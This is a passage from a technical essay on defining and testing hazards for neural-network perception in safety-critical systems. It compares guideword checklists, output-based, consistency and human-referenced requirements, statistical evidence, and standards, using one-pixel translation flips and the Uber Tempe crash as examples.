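This objection justifies using checklists to search for failures. If most unstable pictures share a few recognisable properties, engineers can test those pictures more heavily or keep the machine out of such situations. The argument about pairs still holds, because a distant object is equally distant after the picture moves by one pixel. An engineer who tested single pictures would see some extra errors on distant objects, but would not learn that the classifier recognises the same objects one pixel to the side.

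Nobody knows how well the checklist predicts which photographs are unstable. The typicality score of Azulay and Weiss compares features inside a network, so it may include properties that no analyst could name. To test the checklist, analysts who did not know the classifier's answers could mark its entries in a sample of photographs, half of which the classifier labels differently after a one-pixel translation. The checklist would be a good guide to instability if nearly all the unstable photographs had an entry and few of the stable ones did, but not if both halves had similar entries.

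ObjectNet is the strongest evidence for defining hazards by physical deviations. A guideword analysis that listed its three controlled properties would have led testers to a serious weakness, even if those properties do not explain the whole drop in accuracy. But listing more such properties might help only a little, because the annotated properties that Mayo and colleagues examined did not predict which photographs people found hard.

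### Whether newer models make the problem unimportant

Newer models have weakened the practical case against checklists of physical hazards. The best ones change their predictions less often when an image shifts by one pixel, and they have closed most of the gap between ImageNet and ObjectNet accuracy. A dirty windscreen or heavy fog probably degrades a good modern network's performance more than a small camera movement does, so an engineer with limited time should start with the physical hazards.

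The improvement does not refute the argument, which only requires some pairs of matching pictures with different results. The improvement also varies between models. Larger vision-language models were not reliably steadier, and Claude Opus 4.8 changed over a fifth of its answers after slight changes of exposure. Exposure is on the checklist, but the usual entries cover pictures so dark or bright that details disappear, and the model's answers changed well before that point.

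Checklist entries could be finer, with one for every position of an object. With a total subsampling factor of 32, there are 32² = 1,024 positions relative to the sampling grid. Combining them with the 289 entries relevant to stereo matching would require 295,936 test pictures, before any change of size. A program could easily generate the moved copies, but the test would then only check whether the answer stays the same, and nobody would need to describe what is physically different about each copy.

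## Hazard definitions based on outputs, consistency and human performance

An analyst can define a hazard as an error in the system's output, a change in output when nothing relevant has changed, or a failure on an image that people recognise. These definitions don't specify a physical cause, so they can cover a missed pedestrian whether the cause is fog or a one-pixel translation.

### Guidewords for errors in the system's picture of the scene

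Molloy and McDermid apply guidewords to what a vehicle's perception system reports. The system's output is a "world model", a description of the road and the objects on it. The software that steers and brakes relies on this model and has nothing else to check it against, so Molloy and McDermid treat a significant difference between the model and reality as a potential cause of accidents. Analysts therefore identify ways the model could be wrong before they look for the reasons. The table shows five of the ten guidewords, with examples for a pedestrian.

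| Guideword | Error in the world model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No | A relevant object is missing | The system misses a pedestrian |
| As well as | It contains an object that does not exist | The system reports a pedestrian on an empty road |
| Other than | An object has the wrong class | The system reports a pedestrian as a signpost |
| Late | An object appears too late for a safe response | The car has no time to brake |
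| Intermittent | An object or its class comes and goes between images | The pedestrian disappears and reappears |

Molloy and McDermid added "intermittent" to the standard list because of malfunctions in real perception systems. The term also fits the instability that researchers have measured in near-identical video frames. Molloy and McDermid illustrate it with the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber test car struck in Tempe, Arizona. The car's system repeatedly changed its classification of her and settled on "pedestrian" only 1.2 seconds before impact. The software discarded her earlier path at each change, so at one point it predicted she would move along the turning lanes instead of across the road.

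The same flicker might do little harm in a different design. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a tracker that remembers a stopped car ahead until the detector has missed it in nine consecutive frames. Five more misses then lead to a crash. If the detector missed each frame independently with a probability of 10%, the probability of 14 misses in a row would be 10⁻¹⁴. But if one miss raised the probability of missing the next frame to 90%, the probability of 14 misses in a row would be 0.1 × 0.9¹³, or about 2.5%. An analyst therefore has to know how errors cluster in time, and can't get that from the guideword.

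When Molloy and McDermid apply "intermittent" to the recognition of lane markings, they list four possible causes: a faulty camera, camera data out of range, something in the environment that hides the markings, and "incorrect interpretation of camera data". Aliasing would come under the last, but so would nearly every other fault of a neural network. The entry is correct but doesn't identify a specific cause, so an engineer can't use it to predict which frames the system will misread.

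An engineer can still act on a hazard definition based on outputs. Molloy and McDermid suggest that another type of sensor could meet some of the safety requirements from the analysis. A radar has no camera pixel grid, so it should not fail on the same one-pixel translation as the camera, regardless of why the camera fails.

### A hierarchical method for systems with learned parts

In *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Conmy and colleagues (2022) try to trace output errors back into the learned component. Their method, HILLS, applies guidewords at three levels: the whole system, the process of building the network, and the network's own layers. Their example is an underwater vehicle that uses a camera and the object detector YOLO to find its dock.

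At the system level, the deviation "no action" means the vehicle does nothing while the current pushes it off course. One cause is lost camera data, and one remedy is acoustic guidance. At the development level, "wrong label" leads to low accuracy. Qi and colleagues call this a latent hazard because it can do harm only through the rest of the system. Inside the network, they list an unsuitable pooling layer setting, which loses image information. The remedies are to check whether the network needs that layer and to choose an appropriate type of pooling.

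The pooling entry nearly identifies the fault behind many one-pixel flips, but it doesn't mention stride or aliasing. Loss of information isn't quite the right explanation, since polyphase layers discard just as much. An engineer who followed the entry would need to measure flip rates to find out which change to the pooling helped.

Analysts might never reach that entry, because Qi and colleagues allow a team to skip the innermost level once it has found and mitigated all hazards at the other two. A team that recorded "misclassification" at the system level and added acoustic guidance could reasonably stop there. The new guideword "perturbed" doesn't cover this case, because it applies only to data that an attacker has altered, and here a water current moves the camera.

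Qi and colleagues suggest connecting the levels with a Bayesian network, which calculates how problems at one level change the probability of problems at another. The probabilities in their example are illustrative, and they leave the network's practical use as an open problem.

### Consistency requirements

A consistency requirement specifies how the output should respond when a picture changes but its meaning does not. In *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance* (2020), Hu, Salay and colleagues build each requirement from a precisely defined change, the range over which it may vary, and the correct response of each output. For example, if a pedestrian moves sideways in the picture, a detector's box should move the same distance, and its size and label should stay the same. The detector should not lose any objects or report new ones.

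Engineers can check this with metamorphic testing, in which a program makes altered copies of existing pictures and compares the outputs, so nobody has to label the pictures. Hu and colleagues added noise too faint for people to see to a street scene and ran the detector YOLO v4 on it. The detector then reported a sign as a traffic light, but it also found a car that it had missed without the noise. Both changes violate the requirement, even though finding the car is an improvement.

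The main weakness of a hazard definition based on consistency is that a consistently wrong classifier passes. A program that answers "no pedestrian" to every picture is perfectly consistent. A less extreme case is Chaman and Dokmanić's polyphase network, whose answers on upside-down pictures never changed when the pictures were shifted but were mostly wrong.

*VerifIoU* (2024) defines a related property for runway detectors: changes that experts consider plausible must not degrade correct behaviour. This property covers only images that the detector initially gets right, so the others need a separate accuracy requirement. It also depends on which changes the experts list. They might include haze and rain but forget one-pixel translations.

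Another option is to describe the expected pictures. *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024) requires objects to be uniformly distributed across the picture and the main detail to consist of waves longer than 20 pixels. The condition on position solves a problem for guideword analysis, which is that no single position is the intended one. A test set with every object in the centre would clearly deviate from the uniform distribution. The condition on detail is too weak to rule out aliasing in a typical deep network, because by the sampling theorem a total subsampling factor of 32 requires waves of at least 64 pixels.

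### Requirements tied to human performance

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, use experiments with people to decide how much change a classifier must tolerate. About 2,000 online participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and decided whether it showed a car. Some pictures were originals, and others had one of eight alterations, such as frost, blur or a change of contrast.

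The researchers measured visible damage as Δ = 1 − VIF, where VIF (visual information fidelity) estimates how much of the original visual information survives. A Δ of 0 means no visible damage, and 1 means that nothing is left. For each alteration, they found the Δ at which people's performance dropped significantly. They then wrote two requirements for pictures below that limit:

- **Correctness preservation:** accuracy on the altered pictures must be at least as high as on the originals.
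- **Prediction preservation:** the share of answers that stay the same must be at least as high as under the smallest alterations.

Despite the paper's title, a classifier can meet either requirement without matching human accuracy. In the paper's example, ResNet-50 satisfies correctness preservation with 33% accuracy on both the original and the altered pictures. Correctness preservation would also miss most one-pixel flips, because changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right nearly cancel.

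Prediction preservation counts flips, but it compares them with a baseline that already contains some. If engineers applied it to translations, the flips at one pixel would set the baseline. DINOv2 changed its label on 2.4% of photographs after a random one-pixel translation and on 4.1% after translations of up to nine pixels, so the requirement would cover only the difference of 1.7 percentage points. Limiting one-pixel flips requires an absolute limit.

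None of the 13 classifiers met the requirements with 95% confidence. This is weaker evidence of unreliability than it sounds, because passing requires strong evidence that performance has not fallen at all. A classifier with the same accuracy on both sets would pass at most one time in twenty. ResNet-50 failed under added noise even though its accuracy fell only from 99.53% to 99.08%.

The method also depends on a checklist of physical hazards, since Hu and colleagues chose the eight alterations with the help of CV-HAZOP, after removing its entries about the algorithm and about time. Their measure of visible damage doesn't suit translations either. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) use nearly the same measure in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, and state that it covers only changes to pixel values and that geometric changes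 need further research.

Shen and colleagues compared networks directly with people, which the 2022 study did not do. They collected answers from 7,718 participants on 14 kinds of image alteration, with strengths ranging from invisible to total. No network matched people's accuracy over the whole range. Under Gaussian noise, however, three of the 21 networks were at least as consistent as people over the whole range, and all 21 were more consistent than people when the noise was faint.

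People who see a picture for a fifth of a second are therefore a poor standard for consistency under tiny changes. Similarly, when contrast changed in the 2022 experiment, people's accuracy held up to a Δ of 0.77, but their individual answers became less stable from 0.28. A better argument for one-pixel consistency is that a person with time to look would see no difference between the two pictures.

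### Three requirements for a pedestrian classifier

Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues (2023), in *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, report from interviews that practitioners find it difficult to specify perception requirements in advance and to put numbers on quality. A small example shows why. Suppose a car's software cuts out regions of each camera frame that may contain a person, and a classifier labels each region "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian". One requirement of each type might read:

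1. **Output-based:** while a pedestrian is on or near a crossing and the car is within 50 metres, the classifier shall miss the pedestrian in at most three of any ten consecutive frames.
2. **Consistency:** for at least 99.9% of regions, the label shall stay the same when the region moves by one pixel in any of eight directions.
3. **Human-referenced:** where at least nine in ten people recognise a pedestrian, the classifier shall do so in at least 99.9% of regions.

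The numbers are only examples, and real ones should be based on the harm the car could do. According to *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025), a survey of ways to specify such requirements doesn't address how to derive them from the whole system's safety objectives.

The table shows what each requirement would catch.

| Fragility | Output-based | Consistency | Human-referenced |
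|---|---|---|---|
| One-pixel translation | If it causes enough missed frames | Yes | Only errors on the regions tested |
| Lower accuracy on new photographs | If the recordings are new | No | If the photographs are new |
| Unusual pose or background | If the recordings contain it | No | If the test set contains it |
| Changed resize routine | If the test runs the deployed software | If the test compares both routines | If the test runs the deployed software |

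To test the output-based requirement, engineers would record drives past crossings, mark the pedestrian in every frame and count the misses. The requirement uses a window of ten frames because a limit on consecutive misses would allow the classification to alternate with every frame. If it did, software that discarded a pedestrian's previous path whenever the classification changed, as Uber's did, could never predict where the pedestrian was going.

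The requirement doesn't indicate when misses will occur, so engineers still have to look for causes after a failure. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) describes such a search, which began with a pedestrian detector that gave inconsistent results. Varying one condition at a time revealed systematic failures for children and worse detection in fog. The fog test had five runs per type of pedestrian. A detector that failed in 10% of runs would still have a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of passing all five.

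Consistency is the easiest property to test, because a program can generate shifted copies of each image region. If no label changes in a random sample of 3,000 regions, engineers can claim at least 99.9% consistency with 95% confidence, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. Testing each region and its eight shifted copies takes 27,000 runs of the classifier and no labelling. The copies should be cropped from the full camera frame, so that real content enters at the edge of each region. With circular translations, a polyphase network would score perfectly even if its labels still changed under real shifts in service.

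Under a human-referenced definition, engineers would show each region to ten or more people and test the classifier on the regions that nearly all of them recognise. On new photographs, this could detect a drop in accuracy like the one on ImageNet-V2, where trained people kept their accuracy. But it would leave out regions that people also struggle to recognise, such as a pedestrian in dark clothes at night, even though the pedestrian is in just as much danger.

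Engineers could combine the last two requirements by counting a region as correct only if the classifier also labels all eight neighbours correctly. This score, a form of worst-case accuracy, would expose both flips and steady errors. It needs no extra human labels, because moving a region by one pixel doesn't change whether it shows a pedestrian.

Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*, also argue against separating correct performance from robustness. Under their sample requirement, which suggested the 50-metre distance above, the detector must find pedestrians on or near the crossing under every condition in a list. The list has 252 combinations of camera faults, such as scratches, dirt and misplacement, across five separate groups of faults. Misplacement is either present or absent, so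 a one-pixel movement would presumably count as no misplacement. The detector would still have to find the pedestrian, because the list includes a camera with no faults.

### What a confidence interval leaves out

The 99.9% figures above apply to pictures like those in the test. Even for such pictures, meeting a safety target can require far more evidence. Goldman and Tsotsos cite the International Electrotechnical Commission's limits for parts at its second-highest safety level, which are 10⁻³ failures per use for parts that operate rarely and 10⁻⁷ failures per hour for parts that operate continuously.

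Demonstrating the first limit would take about 3,000 error-free tests. The second can't practically be demonstrated with a test set of images. A camera that takes 30 frames per second produces 108,000 an hour, so if any wrong frame counted as a failure, the limit would be about 10⁻¹² errors per frame. Demonstrating that limit with 95% confidence would take more than three trillion independent frames without an error. Requirements that tolerate brief errors, like the output-based one above, are easier to meet, but their tests must use sequences of frames.

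A fresh test set removes one source of doubt, because nobody has tuned the classifier on it. But its confidence interval covers only random variation in which pictures the collectors drew from one source with one procedure. For a classifier with 75% accuracy on the ImageNet validation photographs, the 95% interval is about ±0.4 percentage points, but the expected drop in accuracy on ImageNet-V2 is about 30 times that margin.

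A simple model shows what would help. Suppose accuracy varies between collections with a standard deviation of τ, and engineers test n pictures from each of k collections. If the average accuracy is p, the standard error of the measured average is

√(τ²/k + p(1 − p)/(kn)).

More pictures per collection reduce only the second term. If p = 75% and τ = 5 percentage points, the standard error is 5.0 points with 10,000 pictures from one collection and 1.6 points with 1,000 pictures from each of ten collections. Engineers with a single collection can't estimate τ, so they will report a standard error of only about 0.4 points.

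The 5-point figure is invented but not extreme. Average accuracy differed by almost 14 points between the hardest and easiest of the three test sets that Recht and colleagues drew from one pool. The model also applies only if future conditions resemble those in the sample. For example, ten collections from one country's streets in summer would give a misleadingly small τ for winter there.

### What standards and regulators ask for

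Standards can require robustness without defining how much is enough. *Introducing The ML FMEA*, a page by the self-driving truck developer Torc, summarises a clause of UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, as requiring learned functions to be "acceptably robust to data variation". A clause this broad could cover one-pixel translations, new cities and a changed resize routine, but a developer could also try to satisfy it by testing only noise and blur.

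*Semantic Robustness Probing via Inpainting* (2026) concerns detectors that stop a saw when a hand comes near the blade. It criticises the usual noise and blur tests for leaving out gloves, sawdust and glare. The paper states that the EU Machinery Regulation applies from January 2027 and that the EU AI Act classes such systems as high-risk, so proof of robustness under realistic conditions is becoming a legal matter.

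Developers should check their requirements against the exact clauses of the official texts for their field rather than rely on another company's summary. These texts include ISO/PAS 8800 for AI in road vehicles, ISO/IEC 24029 for the robustness of neural networks, and the machine learning guidance from EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency.

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), has funded work on adapting HAZOP to AI, though the work does not necessarily reflect HSE policy. Chambers (2025), in *A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems*, proposes guidewords such as "misinterpretation", "overconfidence", "drift" and "generalisation failure" for a self-driving factory cart. "Generalisation failure" fits dataset shift well, since the example is a cart that responds wrongly to an arrangement of obstacles it has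 never met. A one-pixel flip could count as "misinterpretation", but the example for that guideword is glare from a shiny floor, which is a physical deviation.

Chambers also estimates how often the cart would hit something, starting from 0.1 navigation errors a year. A collision happens only if four safeguards all fail: software that detects anomalies (failure probability 0.1), an operator's remote override (0.1), a laser-based system (0.01) and an emergency stop button (0.1). The resulting estimate is 10⁻⁶ collisions a year, ten times better than the target of 10⁻⁵.

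Multiplying these numbers assumes that the safeguards fail independently, and Chambers warns that this may not hold if the anomaly detector was trained on data similar to the main network's. If the detector and the main network always failed together, the estimate would rise to 10⁻⁵, which leaves no margin. The remote override and the stop button both need an alert operator, and if they also failed together, the estimate would rise to 10⁻⁴. A second network adds little protection if its predictions change on the same images as the first's, so engineers should measure how often both networks are wrong together.
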